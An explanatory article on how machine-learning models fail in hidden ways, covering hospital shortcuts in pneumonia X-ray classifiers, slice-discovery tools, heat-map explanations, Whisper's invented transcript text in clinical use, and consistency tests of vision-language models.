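Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on X-rays of other patients from all three sources.

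They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network had a higher AUC on the two hospitals' X-rays combined than on either hospital's alone, which is odd if it used only information from the lungs. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. AUC is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. A network that can identify the hospital can rank all of these pairs correctly without using any information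 from the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from made only 14 mistakes on 30,450 test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have prevented this, because most other parts of the picture could also be used to identify the hospital.

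To show that the pneumonia network used this clue, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
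| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from familiar hospitals. On the Indiana X-rays it did worse with every unbalanced set, but those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia.

The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks each trained on one hospital's data, so combining the hospitals' data may not have harmed its performance there. The danger was that a developer who saw the 0.931 score would expect the same performance elsewhere.

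A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or the wards, and it was right on all 6,254 test images. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored those scanners' images with the colors inverted. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (33%) than on the wards (41%), so a network could have used the scanner as another shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed the inverted colors only when they looked through the images by hand.

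### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays to detect collapsed lungs and other conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labeled each collapsed-lung X-ray in the test set by whether it showed a drain.

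| Patients with a collapsed lung | Share | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The network is useful mainly for patients without a drain, since doctors have already diagnosed the others. Yet patients with a drain count four times as much in the overall score. If the network had merely guessed on every untreated patient, its overall AUC would still have been about 0.85. (By the same arithmetic, the scores of 0.94 and 0.77 should average 0.91, not 0.87, so the three figures probably come from slightly different sets of images.)

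Testing at another hospital would probably not have exposed this shortcut, because doctors elsewhere use chest drains too. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier of this kind may generalize well and still have little clinical value.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing subgroups in advance, which works if someone thinks of the right one. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but it found only 90% of the subtle ones, missing about four of the 38 in the test.

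Finally, they tested whether a simple program could find the drain problem without a radiologist. It sorted the collapsed-lung X-rays into groups using the network's internal numbers, then picked out a group with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first group and 84% of the second, a difference a reviewer could easily spot. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the same program found almost nothing. Metal implants, which made abnormal X-rays much easier to recognize, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

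### Grouping errors by content

Searching for hidden slices in this way is called slice discovery. An influential early program for this is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It first uses a network trained on pictures paired with text to convert each picture into a list of numbers. An X-ray and a sentence that describes it get similar lists, so Domino can later match pictures with words.

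Next, it sorts the pictures into groups that are alike both in content and in the kind of error. For each picture and group, it calculates

size of the group × match in content × (match in correct label × match in the classifier's answer)^γ

and adjusts the groups until the pictures fit them as well as possible. The person running the search chooses γ. At zero, only the size of the group and the content count. A higher value favors groups with a single type of error, such as missed collapsed lungs, even if the pictures in them look less alike.

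To describe a group, Domino averages the lists of numbers for its pictures, subtracts the average for the whole class, and chooses the phrase closest to what remains. Without the subtraction, it might describe every group of collapsed-lung X-rays as "collapsed lung."

Someone then has to collect new pictures that fit the description and check whether the classifier does worse on them, because a program that looks for clusters of errors will also find some that arose by chance.

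Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, including chest X-rays, each with a known slice where the classifier did badly. The slice was rare in the training data, lacked a shortcut the classifier relied on, or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On everyday photos, its first choice of phrase correctly named 35% of the rare slices and 41% of the shortcut slices. The researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

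For shortcuts, sorting cases into correct alarms, false alarms, correct all-clears and misses worked better than Domino's grouping step, though it is a much cruder method. This makes sense if the shortcut is strong, because most of the misses will then be cases that lack it. The radiologist who noticed the missing drains had also started by looking at misses.

### Proposing causes and testing them

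Domino sorts whole images, so it is poorly suited to object detectors. In a street scene with a dozen cars, a detector may miss only the one behind a tree. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Apple that proposes possible causes of error and tests them on individual objects.

A language model first uses only a short description of the task to list conditions likely to cause failures, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, describes objects in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features into more candidate conditions. For each object, GH-ESD has the vision-language model judge whether a condition applies. It converts how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no" into a score from 0 to 1.

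If the condition causes errors, the detector should be wrong more often the more clearly the condition applies. GH-ESD ranks the objects that score above 0.5 and fits straight lines to the error rate over short stretches of the ranking. It keeps the condition if the steepest line rises fast enough. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, but "very distant cars" failed because the errors didn't rise consistently with the score. Choosing the steepest line could favor chance patterns, but a stricter test that corrected for the number of conditions gave almost the same results.

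To evaluate the method, three experts examined the errors of several vision models on about 12,000 photos and defined 42 conditions that cause errors, half of them for object detectors. For the detector conditions, an average of 7.3 of the top ten objects that GH-ESD returned belonged to the condition, compared with 6.3 for the best earlier method. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had replaced all outputs outside the defined conditions with correct answers, which removed the isolated errors and unknown conditions that would complicate a real search.

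GH-ESD scored 6.2 out of ten when it used only the conditions that the language model had listed in advance, and 2.1 when it used only those drawn from the data. Much of its success therefore comes from difficulties that a language model can predict from its training text. A language model could now suggest chest drains because researchers have written about them, but it may not suggest a shortcut that nobody has described yet. The tests covered street scenes, everyday photos and faces, so it is unclear how well the method would work on X-rays.

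### Reading the errors inside the model

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its descriptions from the classifier itself. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, in which the first stage predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size or wing color, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts form an interface that people can read and change, like the word list in the captioning system.

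CB-SLICE uses only images that the model got wrong. It sets each concept to "absent" and then to "present" and measures how much the model's answer changes, giving more weight to the value the model rated more likely. It then groups the errors by the model's predictions for the most influential concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that matter most for membership in it.

One test used a model that adds two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave a wrong sum. The researchers had colored 90% of the pairs of ones red, so uncolored pairs were rare in training and the adding stage had not learned to handle them. CB-SLICE thus showed which stage had failed in each group. Designers would need more varied examples of the digit 3 to address the first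 group and more uncolored pairs of ones to address the second.

On four collections with known slices, between 7.8 and 10 of the top ten pictures belonged to the right slice, depending on the collection and how the model was trained. Domino scored between 4.1 and 8.6 on the same models.

The main limitation of CB-SLICE is that it can explain failures only in terms of concepts someone has already listed. It could identify missing chest drains as the problem only if someone had included drains as a concept, and that person could also have tested for them directly. It is still useful when the list is long, because nobody has to guess which of a hundred concepts matters. Konforti and colleagues did not test it on medical images, and it can't be used on an ordinary network unless someone first builds a concept-based version of that network.

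### What people conclude from the groups

People can draw the wrong conclusion from even a well-chosen group of pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 photos to 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. The photos contained objects such as giraffes, trains or broccoli, and the students could see which objects a model had failed to recognize. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

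The researchers then gathered a larger sample of photos that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

| Where the group came from | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
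| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery program | 49% |
| Errors chosen at random | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. About a quarter of the beliefs people formed from its groups were still wrong, and a company that acted on those wrong beliefs would waste effort on problems its model doesn't have.

The students could not have recognized the wrong descriptions by how well they fit the group. When a description fit at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a description can fit the group and still be wrong because the programs look for errors. Suppose a model does equally well on giraffes in front of trees and giraffes elsewhere. A program may still return a group made up mostly of tree pictures that the model got wrong, and anyone who sees only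 those will conclude that the model does worse when there are trees.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the programs' groups. For 30%, they gave three different ones. The pictures were everyday photos of familiar objects, and people may find it harder to say what a group of X-rays has in common. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools let people check a description on more pictures, including ones that might contradict it.

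### Heat maps and other explanations

Developers also look for shortcuts with heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the network's output. When Zech and colleagues made heat maps for a network they had trained to recognize hospitals, the maps highlighted the metal tokens, but the researchers knew what kind of clue to expect.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods help when nobody suspects the shortcut. In one experiment, networks estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands. The researchers put a hospital tag on the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so some networks learned to use the tag. They then compared heat maps from these networks with those from networks that ignored the tag.

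When the picture contained the tag, heat maps from the networks that used the tag highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a map of the tag alone, four heat map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods were poor at revealing it, even to someone who knew about it.

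The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the rating fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, which were heat maps, rankings of influential training pictures, and measurements of the effect of named concepts. A 3 was still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw the concept measurements rejected the model, with a median of 2. That method works only for concepts that someone has chosen to test.

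One of the measurements compared heat maps only on pictures without the shortcut, which made it a stricter test than many real situations. Most of the collapsed-lung X-rays showed a drain, so a radiologist looking at their heat maps might well have become suspicious.

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained another program to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. On simple drawn shapes with a small square as the shortcut, the program was right 80% of the time with heat maps and 89% with influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

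This shows that the information is there, but not that an auditor could use it. The program learned from 70 networks with the same planted shortcut, while an auditor with one network and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the field needs new techniques to extract this information.

### Audits of medical images in 2025 and 2026

Medical audits still mostly compare recorded groups, such as patients' sex or the type of scan, according to Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, and Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients don't always follow the categories developers have recorded. At least one company has looked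 beyond recorded groups. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, evaluated a chest X-ray model from the Australian developer Annalise.ai for hidden slices of the kind Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described.

Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and scan records as well as pictures. They trained collapsed-lung classifiers on data in which medical devices such as tubes appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung, then checked whether the program could find the resulting errors. Of all the classifiers' errors, 47% involved the planted condition. In the program's best group, the share among the top ten pictures was 57% when the program used pictures alone and 64% when it also used scan records. The gain was modest, but the words that distinguished the group's reports included "tube" and "line," which would have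 been a strong hint to an auditor.

The program did much better when the classifiers failed on X-rays taken from the side. When it used only the scan records, 91% of its top ten pictures were correct, because the records state the angle of each picture. An auditor could have found that failure by simply comparing the recorded groups. When the researchers planted wrong labels instead, only half of the versions they tried beat the share of correct pictures among all errors.

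Halimi and colleagues, of the medical imaging company AZmed, argue that grouping pictures by a network's internal numbers can hide some failures. Networks learn to ignore differences in sharpness or noise, so pictures with a technical flaw may be scattered among normal ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also found that a classifier's own internal numbers worked poorly for grouping, except when the failure was a shortcut. Halimi and colleagues therefore measure how much of each X-ray is broad shapes and how much is fine detail, and group X-rays with a similar balance.

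They trained classifiers on X-rays from one US collection and tested them on that collection and three others. The AUC varied more between the method's groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. For images too unusual to fit any large group, the AUC was often much lower, though in a few cases it was higher. The method can group images without the correct diagnoses, but an auditor needs those diagnoses to find out which groups fail. It also doesn't describe the groups in words, so someone still has to work out whether a scanner, a software setting or something else is responsible.

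Both teams trained their own classifiers on public X-rays, so their results show what the methods can find in tests, not how often hospitals or regulators use the methods.

Researchers still find shortcuts by simpler methods. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a 2026 study of eye disease, combined retinal photographs from several collections. When the researchers checked where the images came from, they found that every image of diabetic retinopathy was 1,024 pixels wide and that images of the six other classes were 512. A rule based only on width correctly separated diabetic retinopathy from the other classes for 11,221 of 11,223 images. The researchers then rebuilt the collection and reported the new results alongside the old.

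## Whisper: speech recognition that invents sentences

Speech recognizers can also learn false associations from their training data. OpenAI trained its recognizer, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Aparin, Popov and colleagues point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) that such data can pair silence, noise or music with unrelated text. Online videos often end with someone thanking the viewers, and Whisper sometimes writes "thanks for watching" when nobody has spoken.

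### From sound to text

A transcription pipeline often starts with a voice detector that removes stretches without speech. Whisper then processes the audio in 30-second windows. In the original version, it measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second, and a trained network called the encoder turns these measurements into lists of numbers. A second network, the decoder, generates the text one word or part of a word at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the text so far to estimate how likely each continuation is. In a clinic, another language model may then write a medical note from the transcript, without access to the audio.

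The decoder is a language model, so it can use context to identify an unclear word. During a pause or a noise, however, the audio provides little information about what comes next, and the decoder relies mostly on what usually follows in written text. When one speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and" and trailed off, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The decoder also uses each invented word to predict the next one, so it can go on to invent a whole sentence.

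As a safeguard against this, Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a window contains no speech, but Radford and colleagues found this estimate unreliable by itself. The software therefore discards a window only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the text is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability under about 37% for each piece of text. A fluent sentence can easily score higher than that, and the software then keeps it even if the no-speech probability is high. According to Aparin and colleagues, the no-speech estimate is also often wrong.

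### Running every recording twice

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The speakers described pictures, retold fairy tales or talked about their lives. The recordings lasted 10 seconds on average, and each contained about one sentence and came with a human transcript.

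The researchers ran every recording through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, because they had noticed that invented text tends to change between runs. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper got most of this right both times, but the first transcript went on to say "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter," and the second added text about sticks and egg wash. The researchers selected recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

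They confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Those recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts over the two runs, so each run invented text for about 1.2% of recordings on average. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. If every 10 seconds of a 15-minute conversation independently carried a 1.2% risk, the chance of at least one invention would be about 66%.

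Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as a website to visit, in 8%. Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella. The false authority category includes "thanks for watching," which would be harmless in many transcripts, so the 38% depends partly on what counts as harmful.

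Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's recordings. The researchers suspected that pauses caused this group bias. Recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group. The researchers' statistical model only partly supports this explanation. It estimates that the difference in pauses raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, and that having aphasia raises them by about 44% even if the pauses are equal, though the second estimate is less certain. Control speakers who paused for a long time were also at greater risk, which an audit that only compared the two groups would have missed.

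These results apply to Whisper as it was in spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings that December, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain the drop, because the same recordings had failed in 312 of 374 earlier runs. The researchers also ran the recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another system might fail on different ones.

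### Tests of newer systems

Other systems also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid people to mark invented words in the output of four Whisper versions and three Nvidia models. They used real earnings calls and picked clips on which the models disagreed, so the rates of invented text they found are much higher than in everyday use. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper on clips without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested several competitors the same way. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested language models that accept speech, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) used ordinary benchmark recordings.

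| Audio | Systems | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Room noise, 42 clips | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% |
| Other sounds without voices, 1,168 clips | Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% |
| Noise only | Qwen3-ASR, FunASR, Seed-ASR | 25% to 29% |
| Difficult clips from earnings calls | Four Whisper versions, three Nvidia models | 21% to 44% |
| Noisy phone calls | Qwen-2-Audio, Voxtral | Up to 20% |
| Ordinary English recordings | Six recent models | About 0.01% |

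Current systems therefore rarely invent text on clear speech but often do when there is little or no speech. Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, but people still download it about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli.

Standard test collections make the problem look small because their makers have usually trimmed the recordings to the speech. Zolkepli searched for obvious failures in two collections that draw on YouTube. He found them in only 0.41% of the clips from GigaSpeech, which is trimmed this way, but in 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which isn't.

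The rate of invented text for the same model also varies with clip length and what counts as an invention. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths. Whisper large-v3 invented text for 52% of them at 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. In their main test of 301,317 files without speech, the rate was 40.3%, and "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the inventions. Zolkepli found that the same model wrote at least a period on every clip without speech, so a study that counts punctuation as invented text would report a rate of 100%.

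### What word error rate hides

Developers usually judge a speech recognizer by its word error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcript:

(wrong words + missing words + inserted words) ÷ words spoken

The sentence about peanut butter has six words. Whisper's first transcript got two of them wrong and inserted nine, so its word error rate is 11 ÷ 6, or 183%. Nobody would overlook that in a single clip, but developers normally average the score over hours of speech. Suppose two transcripts of a 1,000-word interview each contain one kind of mistake:

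| Mistake | Wrong words | Inserted words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" instead of "the," nine times | 9 | 0 | 0.9% |
| One nine-word threat that nobody made | 0 | 9 | 0.9% |

Both transcripts get the same score, although the second could get the speaker into serious trouble. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), Frieske and Shi criticized the measure for not separating misheard words from text unrelated to the sound. In the earnings calls, people marked inventions in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

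Readers can often correct a misheard word, as in Koenecke and colleagues' example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins." But an invented sentence is usually good English and, like the crisp wrong digits in the Xerox scans, gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

Software has trouble spotting these sentences too. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the earnings calls using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of inventions caught. A detector based on Whisper's own confidence measures scored 23.6%, while flagging every clip would have scored about 26%, judging by the error rates reported for other detectors on the same clips. A detector that analyzed the text scored 62.8% when it had a correct transcript for comparison but 37.7% without one, and no correct transcript exists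 in actual use. The best method that didn't need a correct transcript used the decoder's internal numbers and scored about 62%. Every approach missed some inventions, nearly all of them single words like "was."

### Unclear audio and deleted recordings

When OpenAI introduced Whisper in 2022, its word error rate was already close to that of professional transcribers. On 25 recordings, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that people did better by only a fraction of a percentage point. In the same paper, they acknowledged that many of Whisper's remaining errors were "decidedly non-human," including transcripts entirely unrelated to the audio, a problem that the headline scores did not reveal.

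A transcriber who can't make out a passage can mark it as inaudible, so the reader knows something is missing. The person who made the final decisions on the earnings-call clips did this for 14% of them. But marking a passage as inaudible can result in a higher word error rate than guessing. If the scoring software ignores the mark, five words marked as inaudible count as five errors, while a five-word guess with one word right counts as four, even if the wrong words change the meaning.

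Checking a suspicious sentence requires the recording, and some users no longer have it. Burke and Schellmann's Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024), reports that the text Whisper makes up can include medical treatments. The investigation also found that about 30,000 clinicians in 40 US health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, according to IT Brew's summary, *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024). OpenAI advised caution in high-risk fields. Schellmann is also a co-author of *Careless Whisper*.

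Nabla's tool deleted the original audio "for data safety reasons," its chief technology officer said. Futurism reports that the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Unless clinicians had kept their own recordings, they could check a note only against their memory of the visit. Without the audio, nobody can count how many of Nabla's notes contain invented text. The AphasiaBank results can't supply that number, because they came from different patients, recordings and software. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but Nabla could have kept each one until the clinician had checked the note.

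Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the recordings most likely to cause it. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted phone calls, excluded calls with less than 25% speech from its transcript analysis. When its researchers transcribed such calls separately, the most common word was "thank," followed by "beep."

### Looking for the cause inside the model

The simplest remedies leave Whisper unchanged. Barański and colleagues (2025) added noise before or after correctly transcribed speech, which raised the word error rate to 104.8%. Removing the noise with a voice detector called Silero lowered the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and a list of common inventions from the transcript instead lowered it to 17.1%. But the list had to omit Whisper's most common invention, "thank you," because people really say it. Voice detectors also make mistakes. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025),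 in *Calm-Whisper*, cite a test in which Silero was right about only 61% of clips of everyday sounds.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the attention heads of Whisper's decoder. Each head is a small part of the network that determines how much every earlier word influences the next one. The large-v3 decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each. The researchers switched off one head number at a time, apparently in all 32 layers at once, and ran Whisper on 8,732 short clips of city sounds. With all heads on, Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips, most often just the word "so."

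| Change to the decoder | Clips with any text | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

The researchers retrained Whisper on 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder apparently taught it to write nothing, since a blank transcript of any speech has a word error rate of exactly 100%. Retraining only the three heads preserved nearly all of Whisper's accuracy and reduced longer inventions from 742 to 91.

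Wang and colleagues conclude that three of 20 heads account for over 75% of the invented text. They count heads with the same number in all 32 layers as one head, so the three are actually 96 of 640. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer does not necessarily do the same job as head 1 in the next. The researchers also used the same city sounds to choose the heads and to measure the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on other sounds.

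Zolkepli's experiments point instead to the feed-forward layers, which process the information the attention heads gather. He retrained large-v3 in 66 ways and tested the results on real recordings without voices, where the original model produced words for 99.9% of clips. When he adjusted only the attention parts, the best training data lowered that figure only to between 76% and 91%. When he also adjusted the feed-forward layers, it ranged from 24% to 81%. The two studies used different sounds and training methods, so it's unclear which is closer to the truth.

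Zolkepli also found that training on silence and noise alone can make a model ignore real speech. A version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases like "thank you for watching" when a voice actually said them, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on audiobook recordings, which would probably not reveal such a loss.

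Adding computer-generated speech containing those phrases to the training data largely solved this. Zolkepli's best model output words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and 47.8% of the real recordings without voices, and it recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, the test phrases came from the same kind of speech generator as the training phrases, and the model became less accurate in other languages.

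Aparin and colleagues altered the encoder's internal values while Whisper was running, without retraining it. This reduced the rate of inventions that passed Whisper's built-in filter from 86.88% to 27.33%. Changes to the encoder, the attention heads and the feed-forward layers have all helped, so a fix that works in one part of the network doesn't prove that the problem starts there. Similarly, any of three stages could have kept the nonexistent blender out of the photo caption.

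The problem may also spread to other models, because developers use Whisper's transcripts to train new recognizers. They usually filter out obvious inventions first. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves almost no examples in which the correct output is blank, and that the new models therefore never learn to output nothing, although he didn't test any of them.

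## Vision-language models: errors on images that people read easily

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have much the same structure as Whisper, with an encoder followed by a language model. They can discuss a chart or a medical scan at length, yet even some of the best miscount the mugs on a table. Their answers rarely show whether the encoder or the language model caused the error.

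### From pixels to an answer

The software first resizes the picture. Several versions of CLIP, a widely used image encoder from OpenAI, take images of only 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a page of print with 90 characters to a line would have about 2.5 pixels of width per character, so no later stage could read it. Newer models usually accept larger pictures.

The software then cuts the picture into squares called patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, a picture 224 pixels square has 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. The image encoder, a trained network, turns each patch into a long list of numbers that also reflects what surrounds the patch. A connector, often a small network, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted lists along with the user's question and writes the answer.

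Open models typically have this design. The companies behind the leading models publish little about how those models work internally, so most research on the separate stages uses open ones.

The interface here is hundreds of lists of numbers, whereas the captioning system's was a list of words. Usually no single number stands for "steam" or "facing left," so nobody can tell by reading the numbers whether the encoder captured the fact that a mug has no steam. This rules out an oracle substitution by hand.

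### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The researchers wanted to measure how consistently models get simple things right, because most tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve.

Researchers started with models' elementary errors that people had posted on social media, identified 23 basic skills, and wrote 321 new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and require no expertise, and failing it had to look absurd. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

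Next, the researchers wrote four close variants of each question, changing names, order or layout but not the skill tested. They kept only variants that at least one of seven models failed, which left 315 complete families, each with an original question and its four variants. Four people then answered each original question with only pen and paper. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered correctly, and another 115 for ambiguities and other flaws. They removed one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving 544 questions, of which 58% include an image.

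Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

Each question's result is the chance that four answers picked at random from the model's six are all right. It is 1 if all six are right, one third (5 of the 15 possible sets of four) if five are right, and 0 if three or fewer are. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, which is the chance that all 16 picked answers are right. Suppose a model always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. It is right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%, but its score for the family is 33%.

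| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, math and procedures | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
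| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the errors are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and that its answers varied on only a few others. Repeating a question would not expose those errors. Across all 18 models, however, about half the shortfall came from answers that changed between tries.

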